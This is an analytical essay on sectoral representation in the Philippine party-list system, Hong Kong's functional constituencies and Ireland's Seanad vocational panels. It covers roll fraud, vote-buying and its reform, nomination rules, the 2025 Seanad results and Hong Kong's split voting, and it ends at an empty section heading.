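In 2001 the Philippine Commission on Elections approved 154 parties and organisations, including some of the country's main political parties. In *Ang Bagong Bayani v. Commission on Elections*, the Supreme Court ruled that the groups and their nominees had to represent marginalised and under-represented people. It said that the owners of mansions in Forbes Park, a wealthy part of Manila, could not take over a law made for slum dwellers.

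The ruling left the commission to decide who counted as marginalised, and candidates whose claim to that status was doubtful kept running. In 2010 Mikey Arroyo, a son of President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, won a seat as the nominee of a group for security guards and tricycle drivers.

Before the 2013 election the commission became much stricter and disqualified dozens of groups. Fifty-two of them went to the Supreme Court, which replaced the 2001 test in *Atong Paglaum v. Commission on Elections*. It held that the constitution had never reserved the whole party-list system for marginalised sectors. National and regional parties could take part without representing any sector. A sectoral group could nominate someone from outside the sector who had a record of working for it. Major parties that ran candidates in the districts could enter only through a sectoral wing.

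The court had a reasonable textual argument, because the constitution refers to national, regional and sectoral parties. But an advocate is much harder to define than a fisherman, because a politician's lawyer can cite a few speeches and charity events as evidence of advocacy for almost any cause.

The campaign group Kontra Daya judged that 86 of the 156 groups seeking seats in 2025, about 55 per cent, did not represent marginalised people. It used its own criteria, which included links to political dynasties, big business, the police and the armed forces. A group with a politician's cousin on its list may still do useful work for farmers. The count also does not measure lawbreaking, since the 2013 ruling permits much of what Kontra Daya objects to. But it suggests that voters can learn little about who runs a group from its label on the ballot paper.

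### Waiting periods, audits and shorter rolls

A waiting period would have been effective against the 2016 fraud. The family in the linked case joined the engineers' institute on 28 April, and the electoral office had their forms by 2 May. If the law had required a year's membership before registration, none of them could have voted that September. The organisers would have had to plan for a later election and pay for the memberships well ahead of it.

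In Hong Kong, a company that qualifies to vote through a trade association must now have been a member, and have been operating, for the three years before it applies, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Composition, Registration of Electors and Voting System for Functional Constituencies*. The guide sets no equivalent period for individuals.

Three years is long enough to discourage people from setting up a company just to vote in the next election. But the rule also excludes every genuine firm younger than that, which makes the vote a poorer guide to what a fast-moving industry wants. Nor would it necessarily catch a company that traded for three years, joined the roll and then stopped trading, because officials would still have to learn that it had stopped.

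A waiting period for individuals makes graduates, immigrants and people who have recently changed career miss their first chance to vote. The 2016 figures give only a rough upper limit on how many people this would affect. The information technology roll gained 6,404 individuals in a year, more than half of its individual electors. A year's wait would have kept all of them out if they had all just joined their professional bodies, but some had probably been members for years without registering to vote.

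Audits keep out fewer genuine members. Suppose that officials had checked the qualifications of a random sample of the 11,711 individuals on the 2016 roll, and could always spot a false one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of electors who are false and *n* is the sample size. With 118 false names, *p* is about 0.01, so a sample of 100 would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a sample of 300 about 95 per cent. If the officials had sampled only the 6,404 or so newcomers, they would have needed about 160 checks for the same 95 per cent chance.

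One man's credit cards had paid for all the false memberships, so finding one would probably have led to the others. The engineers' institute was in the best position to notice, since several hundred people had joined within weeks on those cards. A body that checked for such payments would catch a careless organiser without turning away qualified applicants.

After the arrests, officials started asking for evidence. CMAB's *Electorate of the Legislative Council Information Technology Functional Constituency*, a written answer from April 2017, says the electoral office had asked every listed body in the sector to recheck its members. The bodies also had to supply proof for new applicants, such as academic certificates or evidence of work experience. This was a temporary measure while the government reviewed who should qualify. The minister expected the electorate to shrink as a result, while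 Mok said many people in the industry wanted it to grow under stricter vetting. A self-taught programmer with a string of short contracts would find it harder to prove her occupation than a salaried engineer with a degree.

Anyone may object to an elector on the provisional roll between 1 and 25 August, but outsiders can check only some entries. The public can inspect the entries for companies and associations, so journalists can trace a dormant firm. Only certain people may inspect the entries for individuals, and they see just the address and the first character of each name. These limits protect voters from harassment, a serious concern in a divided city, but they would also make another group of taxi drivers hard to recognise.

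The government was still reviewing the constituency's eligibility rules in January 2019. The 2021 overhaul then ended individual voting for the seat. According to the notice *Inquiry letters sent to electors* (2021), the electoral office wrote to more than 20,000 functional electors that June because the new law had removed some grounds for registration.

The overhaul reached every part of the electoral system, so the fraud can hardly have been its main cause. It did end this type of fraud in the sector, but for each of the 118 known false members, about 98 other individuals lost their votes. The narrower roll also leaves open the question of which organisations should qualify, since someone who wants influence must now control one of the 71 listed organisations or get a new one listed. Sham nominating bodies raise a similar concern in Ireland.

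Bribery has also become simpler, at least in theory. In 2016 a candidate needed 4,840 of the 9,678 votes cast to win the information technology seat. In a two-way race for the seat that replaced it, 36 votes would be enough, and a briber would no longer have to fake anyone's qualifications.

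## Nominating and electing candidates in a small electorate

The voters for Ireland's vocational panels are politicians, so nobody can pad the roll with false farmers or trade unionists. Candidates, however, need a nomination and some experience of the panel's field. In the system's early years, people abused the nominations and bought votes.

### How a panel election works

The Seanad has 43 panel members. University graduates elect another six senators, and the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, appoints 11. Article 18 of the constitution requires panel candidates to have "knowledge and practical experience" of their panel's field. The fields are broad. The Administrative Panel covers voluntary social work as well as public administration, and the Cultural and Educational Panel includes law and medicine, so people from unrelated professions can compete for the same seats.

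Either a registered nominating body or a group of four members of parliament can nominate a candidate. The Clerk of the Seanad, who runs the election, keeps the register of nominating bodies and revises it every year. A body must be mainly concerned with the panel's interests and representative of them, and it can register for only one panel. Each member of parliament can help nominate only one candidate. The law divides candidates into two sub-panels according to who nominated them. In Irish politics, the nominating bodies' sub-panel is called "outside" and the parliamentary one "inside". Both appear on the same ballot paper, but a minimum number of senators must come from each.

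The number of candidates a body may nominate depends on how many bodies have registered for the panel. The Clerk doubles the largest number of senators who could come from the outside list, divides by the number of bodies, and rounds up. On the Labour Panel, at most seven senators can come from the outside list and two bodies have registered, so each may nominate 14 ÷ 2 = 7 people. The figures below for January 2025 come from the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Seanad General Election, January 2025 and Bye-Elections to 2020-2025 Seanad* (2026), the Irish parliament's official record of the results.

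| Panel | Seats | Minimum from each list | Registered bodies | Nominations per body | Quota, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and Educational | 5 | 2 | 35 | 1 | 190.8 |
| Agricultural | 11 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 95.7 |
| Labour | 11 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 95.8 |
| Industrial and Commercial | 9 | 3 | 48 | 1 | 114.7 |
| Administrative | 7 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 143.6 |

Each elector gets five ballot papers, one per panel, and ranks the candidates on each. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and any surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. When nobody has a surplus, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those votes are transferred in the same way.

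Because the electorate is small, the counting staff treat each vote as 1,000 units, which lets them transfer part of a vote. The quota in units is 1,000*V* ÷ (*S* + 1) + 1, ignoring any fraction, where *V* is the number of valid votes and *S* the number of seats. The Agricultural Panel had 1,148 valid votes and 11 seats in 2025, so its quota was 1,148,000 ÷ 12 + 1, or 95,667 units, slightly less than 96 votes.

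Article 19 of the constitution allows Parliament to pass an ordinary law letting a vocational group or association elect some senators directly. The corresponding panel would lose the same number of seats. For example, a farmers' organisation might choose four senators, leaving politicians to elect seven from the Agricultural Panel.

No parliament has ever passed such a law, which would reduce its members' own influence because they vote in the panel elections. De Valera's view that vocational groups were too poorly organised to elect senators is harder to defend now that 120 bodies have met the conditions for the register. But some of them, such as the Irish Greyhound Owners and Breeders Federation, one of the 12 on the agricultural list, would be odd choices to elect a legislator for a whole industry.

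### The Ballingarry tenants' association

Nomination rules were much looser in 1938, when politicians elected the new Seanad twice, in March and August. According to History Hub, an Irish history website, a nominating body or any two members of the Dáil, the lower house, could put a candidate forward. One of the bodies, the Ballingarry Cottage Tenants and Rural Works Association, came from a Limerick village of fewer than 500 people but had the same nominating power as the entire trade union movement.

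Two of the association's nominees won seats that year, both from Fianna Fáil, de Valera's governing party. Richard Anthony, an independent Dáil member from Cork, called the association "purely a bogus organisation" and said it kept no books and had no treasurer or secretary. The Labour Party boycotted the election, complaining that such bodies helped the government's associates take seats at the workers' expense. Nominees of the Royal Irish Academy, the College of Surgeons and the teachers' associations won no seats.

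A sham organisation could put candidates on the ballot paper, but it had no votes. The two Ballingarry senators still needed the votes of Dáil members and councillors, many of whom belonged to Fianna Fáil. The Royal Irish Academy could nominate a distinguished scholar, but it had no party to vote for him. A stricter register would have kept the association out, but its nominees would probably have found another sponsor.

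An official commission on vocational organisation similarly concluded in 1943 that the Seanad's vocational character had "never been permitted to survive the workings of party conflict". The senators had split along party lines in 1938 over the choice of their deputy chairman.

### The price of a seat

Until 1947 about 355 electors filled all 43 panel seats in Ireland's Seanad in a single contest. They were the 138 Dáil members and seven councillors from each of 31 county and borough councils. In the first election 330 people voted, so the quota, the number of votes that guaranteed a seat, was eight (330 divided by 44, plus one, ignoring the fraction). An official in the Department of Agriculture warned that an unscrupulous candidate needed to buy only eight or nine votes.

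Rumours of bribery began with the August election, in which some candidates who had received few or no votes in March came top or won on the first count. The police investigated, but one elector withdrew his allegation and said a friend had been joking. After the 1943 election, members of several parties repeated the claims. T. F. O'Higgins of Fine Gael, the main opposition party, said that taking part in bribery depended on a man's bank account rather than his politics.

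De Valera complained that each witness sent investigators to somebody else, who then denied everything. The Department of Justice recommended a tribunal of inquiry, but the government refused to set one up.

The police got their evidence in 1944, when a detective posed as a councillor. James Derwin, a civil servant in the Department of Education, paid a real councillor £65 for his vote and then paid the detective £50. Derwin pleaded guilty to six counts of bribery, and the court released him on a three-year bond for good behaviour. His stepbrother John Corr, a former chairman of Dublin County Council, denied the charges, but a judge convicted him on two counts, over offers of £60 and £50, and jailed him for three months. History Hub describes this as the first such conviction in the state's history.

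Derwin's £115 was more than a quarter of his yearly pay, and the prosecution called him a pawn of other people. He and Corr said they were buying votes for others, but nobody else faced charges. An appeal judge said there was no legal evidence against the men they had named. The convictions prove that people offered and paid bribes, but they do not show how many seats the bribes decided.

Buying a seat at the recorded prices would have made financial sense only if the senator kept it long enough to recover the bribes. A senator earned £360 a year, free of income tax. Eight votes at £50 each would have cost £400, and nine at £65 would have cost £585, so a seat won entirely with bribes would have cost 13 to 20 months' pay. Senators who won in August 1938 kept their seats until 1943 and earned about £1,800. But those who won in 1943 faced another election within a year, and a buyer could not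 know in advance how long the next Dáil would last.

These figures probably overstate the cost in 1938, since the prices come from 1944 and most candidates must have had a few genuine supporters. A candidate with five such supporters might have needed to buy only three votes, for about £150. A seat also brought prestige and access to ministers.

Buyers also took a risk, because some sellers cheated. Electors kept their ballot papers for two weeks, and the papers were large enough for an elector to sell a first preference, change the "1" to a "10", and sell the first preference again, so a careful buyer would want to handle the paper himself. Derwin took the ballot papers from both of his sellers, and the real councillor told him to mark one himself.

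### What the 1947 Act changed

By 1947 de Valera accepted that some senators had bought their seats, although he thought people exaggerated how many. The Seanad Electoral (Panel Members) Act gave votes to the outgoing senators and to all county and city councillors, which raised the electorate to about 900. It also gave each panel a separate election and ballot paper. The table shows how these two changes affected the quota, assuming every elector votes.

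| Number of voters | One contest for 43 seats | Panel with 11 seats | Panel with 5 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330, as in March 1938 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 900, after the Act | 21 | 76 | 151 |

Splitting the contest raised the quota more than enlarging the electorate did. Together, the two changes meant that a candidate needed at least 76 votes. Buying them at £50 each would have cost £3,800, more than ten years of a senator's salary. A buyer would also have had to make 76 separate deals, and any of the sellers might have been a detective. But each elector now had five votes to sell instead of one.

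The Act also required electors to mark their ballot papers in front of an authorised person, such as a county registrar or a senior police officer, and then post them. A briber could no longer fill in the paper or watch someone else do it. A few electors lose their votes by not following this procedure correctly. In 2025 the Clerk rejected all the ballot papers from 14 electors because of missing or incomplete seals and declarations.

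Parliament also tightened the nomination rules. The Act defined nominating bodies more closely, required four members of parliament instead of two to nominate a candidate, and created the two sub-panels. Frank Sherwin, an independent Dáil member, later pointed out that someone with three signatures might be willing to pay for the fourth.

History Hub found no evidence that this had happened, and no later allegations of vote-buying like those of the 1940s. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because officials had also found no evidence until the police set a trap. The higher quota is a better reason to think that bribery became rare.

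### Who won with outside nominations in 2025

The register for the January 2025 election included the Law Society, the Irish Congress of Trade Unions and the Alzheimer Society. Together, the 120 registered bodies could have nominated 144 people but nominated 71. Twenty-two of the nominees won seats, and the official list describes all of them as current or former politicians. Eighteen nominees were listed without any political office, and all of them lost.

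Adrian Cummins, chief executive of the Restaurants Association of Ireland, had nominations from eight bodies, including those for hotels, off-licences and hardware shops, and received eight first preferences. Joan Carthy of the Irish Wheelchair Association had nine nominations and received 21 first preferences. The engineers' professional body nominated a chartered engineer who got two first preferences, and a university teachers' federation nominated a lecturer who got none.

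Some of these people may barely have campaigned. An organisation can nominate a person without their consent, and the law provides no way to withdraw, according to the *Post Electoral Event Review* (2025) by Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission. The commission wants the law changed so that nobody appears on a ballot paper unwillingly. But reluctance seems unlikely to explain why all 18 lost.

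The Labour Panel is the closest modern comparison with Ballingarry. Its two nominating bodies are the Congress, which represents most of the country's unions, and the Irish Conference of Professional and Service Associations, whose registered address is that of an association of insurance and financial brokers. Each can nominate seven candidates. In 2025, one of the five people whom only the Congress nominated won a seat, as did three of the four whom only the Conference nominated. Both bodies nominated the fifth winner.

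Michael Smyth, who led Fórsa, a large public-service union, until 2024, was one of the Congress's losing candidates, with 41 first preferences. Robbie Gallagher, a senator and estate agent nominated by the Conference, came top with 115.

A professional body might prefer to nominate a politician because a senator with party support is likely to win and may remember who helped. A respected engineer who gets only two votes cannot help engineers in the Seanad. The Irish Kidney Association, for example, nominated Mark Daly, a sitting Fianna Fáil senator, who came first on the Administrative Panel with 169 first preferences. Kidney patients could not vote for him, but they may well have gained a useful ally.

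Some of the politicians know their field. P. J. Murphy, whom the Native Irish Honey Bee Society nominated, is a farmer and beekeeper as well as a county councillor. Nessa Cosgrove, the only winner nominated by the Congress alone, had worked as a campaigner for SIPTU, the country's largest union.

### The test of experience

On 8 January 2025 the Clerk held a sitting to check that every candidate was qualified. Candidates and their agents could refer disputed cases to a High Court judge, Richard Humphreys, whose decision was final. The Clerk accepted all the nomination papers, but one case went to the judge, who ruled that the candidate was not qualified and removed them from the outside list for the Agricultural Panel. An Coimisiún Toghcháin, whose staff attended, does not name the candidate or give the judge's reasons. Nobody broadcasts these sittings or publishes what happens in them.

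The test excluded one person out of more than 110. The official list gives each remaining candidate's qualification in one line, usually by repeating the name of the panel's field. Gallagher, the estate agent, and Pat Casey, a hotelier and public representative, were both listed as having "knowledge and practical experience of labour". Frances Black, a senator, professional singer and charity head, qualified for the Industrial and Commercial Panel.

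These decisions are defensible. A hotelier has practical experience of labour from employing people, and the constitution does not say whether a candidate must be an employer or a worker. Black runs an organisation, and singing is also a business. But most working adults could pass this test for several panels, so it does little to bring specialists into the Seanad. Without published reasons, future candidates will also find it hard to know where the limit lies.

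### How parties use the two lists

Thirty-seven of the 43 senators who won panel seats in 2025 belonged to parties. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, which formed a coalition government that January, won 13 each. Sinn Féin won six, Labour two, and the Green Party, the Social Democrats and Aontú one each. The other six were independents.

Inside nominations are scarce because each needs four signatures and a member can sign only once. A party with 20 members of parliament can nominate five candidates this way and needs outside bodies to sponsor any others. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael candidates won 19 of the 22 seats that went to outside nominees but only seven of the 21 that went to inside ones. All six Sinn Féin winners were inside candidates.

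Independents and small parties sign each other's nominations. Black and Eileen Flynn, both independent senators, did this for each other. Victor Boyhan, also an independent, signed his own.

Each list is guaranteed a minimum number of seats, which gives a party a reason to run candidates on both. At least three of the seven seats on the Administrative Panel must go to each list, so neither can win more than four. Once four inside candidates have won, the remaining inside candidates are eliminated, even those with more votes than their outside rivals. A party whose candidates were all inside could lose a seat this way. An Coimisiún Toghcháin notes that the rule did not affect any result in 2025. Since 1989 outside candidates have won between 19 and 24 of the 43 seats at each general election, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 16.

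Party organisation also affects how votes are spread. Sinn Féin had four candidates on the Labour Panel. Chris Andrews and Maria McCormack, both inside candidates, received 94 and 90 first preferences, each just short of the quota. Paul Gavan and Daithí Doolan, whom the Congress had nominated, received ten and five, although Gavan was a sitting senator and a former union official. The party had presumably told its electors to divide their votes between Andrews and McCormack.

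The transfers are better evidence, because readers can work out from the official record where a winner's votes went next. Mark Daly had 169 first preferences on the Administrative Panel and a surplus of 25,374 units. Of his ballot papers, 167 named another candidate who was still in the race, so each passed on 151 units (25,374 ÷ 167, dropping the fraction). Two of Daly's Fianna Fáil colleagues, Fiona O'Loughlin and Diarmuid Wilson, gained 14,647 units (97 papers) and 3,775 units (25 papers) respectively. Almost three-quarters of his supporters therefore chose one of these two next, although the ballot paper did not mention parties.

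This is narrower evidence than a seat count because it covers only one candidate's supporters. Some of them may also have admired O'Loughlin's work, which included chairing a parliamentary committee on dementia. But 122 out of 167 is a lot of agreement with 16 other candidates to choose from.

A party's candidate who loses a panel election can still enter the Seanad, because the Taoiseach appoints 11 senators. The count ended on 3 February, and the Taoiseach made his appointments on 7 February. Six of the 11 had lost in the panels, and all six belonged to the governing parties. One was Lorraine Clifford-Lee, whom the Irish-language organisation Conradh na Gaeilge had nominated for the Cultural and Educational Panel.

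### A margin of less than one vote

The Clerk received envelopes from 1,164 electors. An Coimisiún Toghcháin gives a turnout of 99.3 per cent, based on 1,172 electors, while the Houses of the Oireachtas count 1,171. The difference matters little, but a much smaller number decided the last seats on the Agricultural Panel.

After 23 rounds of counting, six candidates remained for five seats. Angela Feeney, a Labour councillor, was last with 78,513 units, 116 behind Maria Byrne, a Fine Gael senator, who had 78,629. The gap was less than an eighth of one vote. Feeney was eliminated and the other five won seats. Before the count, the Clerk had rejected the papers of 14 electors, each of whom could have added a whole vote to the panel.

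The Clerk must repeat a round of counting if a candidate asks, and he did so once on this panel. He can refuse to recount the whole election if he is satisfied with the result. He refused one such request here and two on other panels. An unsuccessful candidate then petitioned the High Court for a full recount, also arguing that observers could not properly see the rounds after the first. According to An Coimisiún Toghcháin, no one had previously used this kind of petition to challenge the result of an election to either house.

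The case was still before the court in June 2025. The official record, published in 2026, gives the original figures and lists Byrne among the 11 winners, with no sign that the petition had changed the result.

Ordinary elections can also be very close, but it is unusual for the electors to be politicians who deal with the candidates regularly. Many must know roughly how their colleagues voted. Marking a ballot paper in front of an official keeps it secret from strangers, but a party can still work out from a careful count of first preferences that somebody ignored its instructions.

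### Hong Kong's seats without an election

Irish law requires every panel election to be contested, at least formally. Each sub-panel must have at least two more candidates than the maximum number of senators who can be elected from it, and the Taoiseach must nominate more people if it falls short. In 2025 two inside sub-panels were one candidate short. The Taoiseach added a councillor to each, and neither was elected.

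In Hong Kong, a candidate who has no opponent takes the seat without a vote. Five functional seats went uncontested in 1985. About a third of the 30 functional seats went uncontested in 1998 and 2000, 11 did in 2004, and 14 did in 2008. In 2012, 16 of 35 went uncontested, and in 2016, 12 of 35 did. Five of the 35 belonged to District Council (Second), which was contested both times, so more than half of the 30 older seats had no contest in 2012.

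Most of the uncontested seats were in business sectors with small corporate rolls, while doctors, lawyers and teachers usually had a choice of candidates. Agreement alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because companies in one trade compete and often disagree about regulation. But where there are only around 100 electors, a candidate can find out before nominations close whether he has a majority, and a rival who expects to lose has little reason to annoy the large firms by standing. The contest may therefore take place in private, where smaller firms on the roll have less influence and employees have none.

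The pattern ended after Beijing's 2021 reform. Every functional seat had more than one candidate in December 2021 and again in December 2025, but new nomination and vetting rules gave the authorities more control over who could stand. A count of uncontested seats is therefore a much less useful warning sign now than it was before 2021.

Hong Kong also had an early bribery case like the Irish ones. In 1991 Gilbert Leung won the functional seat for the Regional Council, a body that ran local services in the New Territories. The only voters were the council's members, fewer than 40 politicians who all knew each other. A court jailed him in 1993 for offering bribes to fellow councillors. The case gave the British government an example when it argued for larger functional electorates.

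The Regional Council seat had the same weakness as the Seanad before 1947. A candidate needed fewer than 20 votes and could approach each voter personally. Ireland enlarged the electorate and held a separate election for each panel, which left politicians in control but made their votes expensive to buy. Hong Kong widened its rolls in 1995, but the change did not last beyond the handover. A candidate can still win some of its seats, such as finance, with fewer than the 76 votes that the easiest Irish panels required after the 1947 reform.

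## Deciding what powers sector members hold

Members of a sector chamber may have the power to advise, to delay laws or to block them. As those powers grow, their seats become more valuable to outsiders, so it matters more if the seats are easy to win.

Suppose a government proposes a law requiring private hospitals to employ more nurses, which would cost the owners £10 million a year, and the owners control the sector chamber. If the chamber can only advise, the owners can state their objections, but ministers may ignore them. If it can delay the law by 90 days, the owners save about £2.5 million. If it can block the law, they save £10 million every year until someone finds a way to overcome the block. They can also offer to drop their objection in return for something else.

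The power to block laws favours people who want to keep the existing ones. The owners could use it to stop the new staffing rules, but nurses who won control of the chamber could not use it to introduce them.

Germany's economic council could only advise, Ireland's Seanad can delay bills, and Slovenia's council can make the lower house vote on a bill again. Hong Kong's functional members could block a proposal, but only as a group and only when it came from another legislator.

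### Hong Kong's two majorities

Under Annex II of the Basic Law, a government bill needed a majority of the members present. A bill, motion or amendment from an individual member needed two separate majorities, one among functional members and one among all other members. Until 2004 the second group included some members chosen by the Election Committee, but from then until 2021 it contained only geographical members.

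Between 2004 and 2012 each group had 30 members. If all 30 functional members were present, a legislator's proposal needed 16 of their votes, so 15 opponents could block it even if the other 45 council members supported it. China Brief's *Functional Constituencies And Hong Kong's Legco Elections* (2004) mistakenly gives the number needed for a veto as 16, which is the number needed to pass. The geographical members had the same power over proposals from functional members.

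The table compares two invented votes with two real ones from the 2008–09 session, taken from the South China Morning Post's *Split voting is crippling Legco, critics warn*. The geographical votes on the Link motion are the totals minus the functional votes.

| Proposal | Geographical members | Functional members | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator's motion (invented) | 30 for, 0 against | 15 for, 15 against | 45–15 | Lost |
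| A government bill (invented) | 5 for, 25 against | 26 for, 4 against | 31–29 | Passed |
| Motion on buying back Link shares, December 2008 | 18 for, 4 against | 9 for, 13 against | 27–17 | Lost |
| Amendment on care for the elderly, January 2009 | 15 for, 0 against, 6 abstained | 10 for, 6 against, 8 abstained | 25–6 | Lost |

Leung Ka-lau, the functional member for doctors, proposed a motion asking the government to buy back the shares of The Link, a trust that had taken over the shopping centres and car parks on public housing estates. Other functional members blocked it.

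The amendment on care for the elderly failed because of abstentions. It needed a majority of the members present in each group, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against, while leaving the room made a majority easier to reach. Ten of the 24 functional members present voted in favour, but the amendment needed 13.

The 14 functional members who won unopposed in 2008 would not always have agreed, but when they did, they needed only one more colleague to block a legislator's proposal.

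Legislators could also propose less than the rule suggests. Smyth, Bianco and Chan, in *Legislative Rules in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* (2019), explain that members could not introduce proposals affecting public spending or how the government worked without the chief executive's written consent, which no chief executive had ever given. They could propose amendments to government bills and move motions, which express an opinion but do not change the law. Most of the proposals that failed under split voting were motions or amendments to motions.

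### How many proposals failed

The highest count for a single session comes from Catholic Monitors, a group that had followed the council for two decades. It found that split voting had stopped a record 98 proposals in 2012–13, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals*. If it counted every proposal with more supporters than opponents, the figure is too high, because some of those would also have failed under an ordinary majority rule. For example, a proposal with 20 votes for, 15 against and ten abstentions would fail under either rule because 20 is less than half of the 45 members.

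The monitors also noticed more abstentions among members of the pro-Beijing DAB. One monitor asked whether the party was trying to avoid both voting against its working-class supporters and backing the pro-democracy camp.

In the 2008–09 session, more than a third of the motions from pro-democracy members failed, compared with one in six from pro-government and functional members. More than half of the pro-democracy members' amendments to motions failed, compared with a quarter of the other group's. These figures include proposals that most of the council opposed, so they partly measure how many allies each camp had.

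Leaving aside motions to adjourn, members passed 38 of the 55 motions in the Legislative Council's *Motions not intended to have legislative effect (Year 2004 - 2005)*. The totals were the same in its *Motions not intended to have legislative effect (Year 2006 - 2007)*. Many of the motions that passed were hard to oppose, such as one on protecting trees. Those that failed in the two sessions included motions on universal suffrage and the minimum wage, and one called "Shortcomings of functional constituencies".

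China Brief reviewed seven years of votes and found that the two groups split mainly over constitutional reform, holding the executive to account, and labour rights. Only labour rights has much to do with anyone's trade. A motion about the killing of protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989 also failed regularly. The South China Morning Post's *Pro-Beijing Hong Kong legislator breaks ranks to back June 4 memorial motion* reports its 17th defeat since 1999. It is hard to see how its defeat benefited the insurance or catering sectors.

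These counts cover a few sessions and measure different things, so they cannot be scaled up into a total for 1998 to 2020. The Legislative Council's *Voting Result Database* lists each member's votes in machine-readable form, so a researcher could use it to find every recent proposal that had the support of a majority of the members present but lost in one group.

### What the voting records show

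Smyth and her co-authors studied 629 recorded votes from the first halves of the terms that began in 2008 and 2012. They left out proposals decided by voice vote, all of which passed, and proposals that opposition members submitted in bulk to waste time. They used a logit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to see how much a proposal's chances of passing depended on who made it.

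In this model the probability of passing is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the sum of the scores for a proposal's characteristics. The starting score is 0.03. A government proposal adds 3.9, and a legislator's amendment to a government proposal subtracts 2.6. The score also falls as the proposer's views move away from those of the DAB. Putting the published scores into the formula gives these approximate results:

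| Proposal | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Government proposal | 98% |
| Motion from a typical DAB member | 50% |
| Motion from a typical Democrat | 20% |
| Amendment to a government proposal, from a typical DAB member | 7% |
| Amendment to a government proposal, from a typical Democrat | 2% |

The government lost once in the sample, on an amendment to a telecommunications bill. Amendments from DAB members rarely passed, even though the DAB was allied with the government. The alliance did not help them much when a proposal could change the law.

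To explain the pattern, Smyth and colleagues used legislators' past votes to place them on a map with two axes, one for democratic reform and one for economic policy. They then calculated the "uncovered set" for the functional members and for the geographical members. One proposal covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and to everything the other could beat. The uncovered set contains the proposals that no other proposal covers, and a majority is likely to end up with one of these. For the council elected in 2012, the two sets did not overlap, so no proposal was likely to win lasting majorities in both groups.

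The map places members according to their votes, so it is less independent of the result than it looks. A functional member who voted with the government out of agreement would appear in the same place as one who did so for fear of losing a licence. The study is therefore good evidence that the government controlled what passed, but it provides little evidence about whether individual sectors were captured.

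A simulation also showed an odd weakness in the system, as the veto worked best when the groups disagreed. In the simulated council, the DAB gained two more geographical seats, giving pro-government members an 18–17 majority in that group. The two sets then overlapped, so legislators could in theory agree on amendments the government disliked.

### The minimum wage

The early votes on a minimum wage do not support critics of split voting, who often give the minimum wage as their first example. In April 1999 Lee Cheuk-yan, a trade unionist with a geographical seat, moved a motion in favour of one and got nine votes. He got nine again in 2000. The member-by-member record in Wong's *Newspaper portrayal and legislative voting process* shows that most of the Democratic Party abstained in 1999 and voted against in 2000.

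| Vote | Votes for | Democratic Party | Liberal Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, April 1999 | 9 | 1 for, 10 abstained, 2 absent | 8 against, 2 absent |
| Motion, May 2000 | 9 | 1 for, 9 against, 3 absent | 6 against, 4 absent |
| Motion, April 2002 | 19 | 9 for, 3 absent | 7 against, 1 absent |
| Government bill, July 2010 | Passed | 8 for, 1 absent | 2 for, 1 absent |

The business-minded Liberals predictably opposed Lee. But the Democrats who did not support Lee included Martin Lee and Lee Wing-tat, whom the Hong Kong Year Books list as members for geographical constituencies. Nine votes would have lost under any voting rule, and the 19 votes in 2002 would have been a majority only if fewer than 38 of the 60 members had been present.

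Opinion shifted after newspapers reported in February 2001 that a contractor was paying a public toilet cleaner HK$7 an hour for shifts of more than 12 hours. In 2006 the press found that Kowloon Motor Bus, a company with a vote in the Transport constituency, was paying cleaners as little as HK$8.30 an hour.

Further motions failed in October 2004 and November 2006. Wong Kwok-hing, who moved the second, held one of the three labour seats, so he was representing the constituency that elected him. These two motions are more likely than the earlier ones to have been defeated by split voting, but the official lists give the results without the totals for each group.

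Hong Kong's minimum wage law came from the government. Donald Tsang, the chief executive, had included the issue in his 2005 platform, and in 2006 he tried a voluntary scheme for cleaners and security guards before turning to legislation. As a government bill, it needed only one majority of the members present, rather than separate majorities among functional and geographical members, and it passed in July 2010. The first rate, from May 2011, was HK$28 an hour. In 2010 Tommy Cheung, the Liberal Party member for the catering sector, had suggested HK$20, and newspapers had called his party unscrupulous.

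By then the Liberals had lost their geographical seats, and the party's three remaining members all sat for functional constituencies. Their change of mind counts in favour of functional members, or is at least evidence that public anger could influence them. Wong credits newspaper coverage for the change. He sorted 2,764 articles from three newspapers by their attitude to a minimum wage, compared them with how the parties voted, and interviewed Cheung, who told him the press had helped the party understand what the public and business groups wanted.

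The article counts do not fit the votes very well, though. Positive articles outnumbered negative ones 34 to 16 in 2000, when Lee got nine votes, but there were six of each in 2002, when he got 19. Wong claims only a correlation, and his argument depends mostly on a few articles that politicians answered or remembered.

The law left out nearly 280,000 live-in domestic workers, most of them from the Philippines and Indonesia, as Lee (2010) reported for the Associated Press. Functional constituencies probably don't explain this exclusion, because ordinary households, whose members vote in geographical constituencies, would have paid the higher wages, and the workers themselves generally could not vote.

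### Competition law

In October 2004 the council rejected a motion by Fred Li, a Democrat, that supported a fair competition law. Three months later it passed a motion by Selina Chow of the Liberal Party for a competition law covering only the oil industry. Li's attempt to amend that motion failed.

The difference makes sense if members were thinking about their own sectors. Bus companies, hauliers and restaurants buy fuel, so they would gain from competition among oil companies, but a general law would also apply to them. This is only an inference from the two results. Chow held a geographical seat, and party rivalry could also explain why Li lost.

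David Webb of Webb-site used a competition law as his example of what 15 functional votes could block, though strictly they could block only a legislator's call for one. The government introduced its own bill in 2010, and business groups, including many that represented small firms, complained that it was vague and its penalties were too heavy. In 2011 officials offered to cap fines at a tenth of a firm's Hong Kong turnover for at most three years, and to drop the right of private parties to start their own cases. The council passed the law in June 2012, and it took full effect in December 2015. It controls mergers only in telecommunications and exempts most public bodies.

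Business therefore delayed and weakened the law without winning a vote against it. Voting records do not show this influence, because the government made its concessions before the final vote. Ministers needed a majority, and functional members supplied most of their reliable votes. But governments elsewhere also soften competition bills when businesses complain, so it is hard to tell how much the functional seats added to business's influence.

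### The groups after 2021

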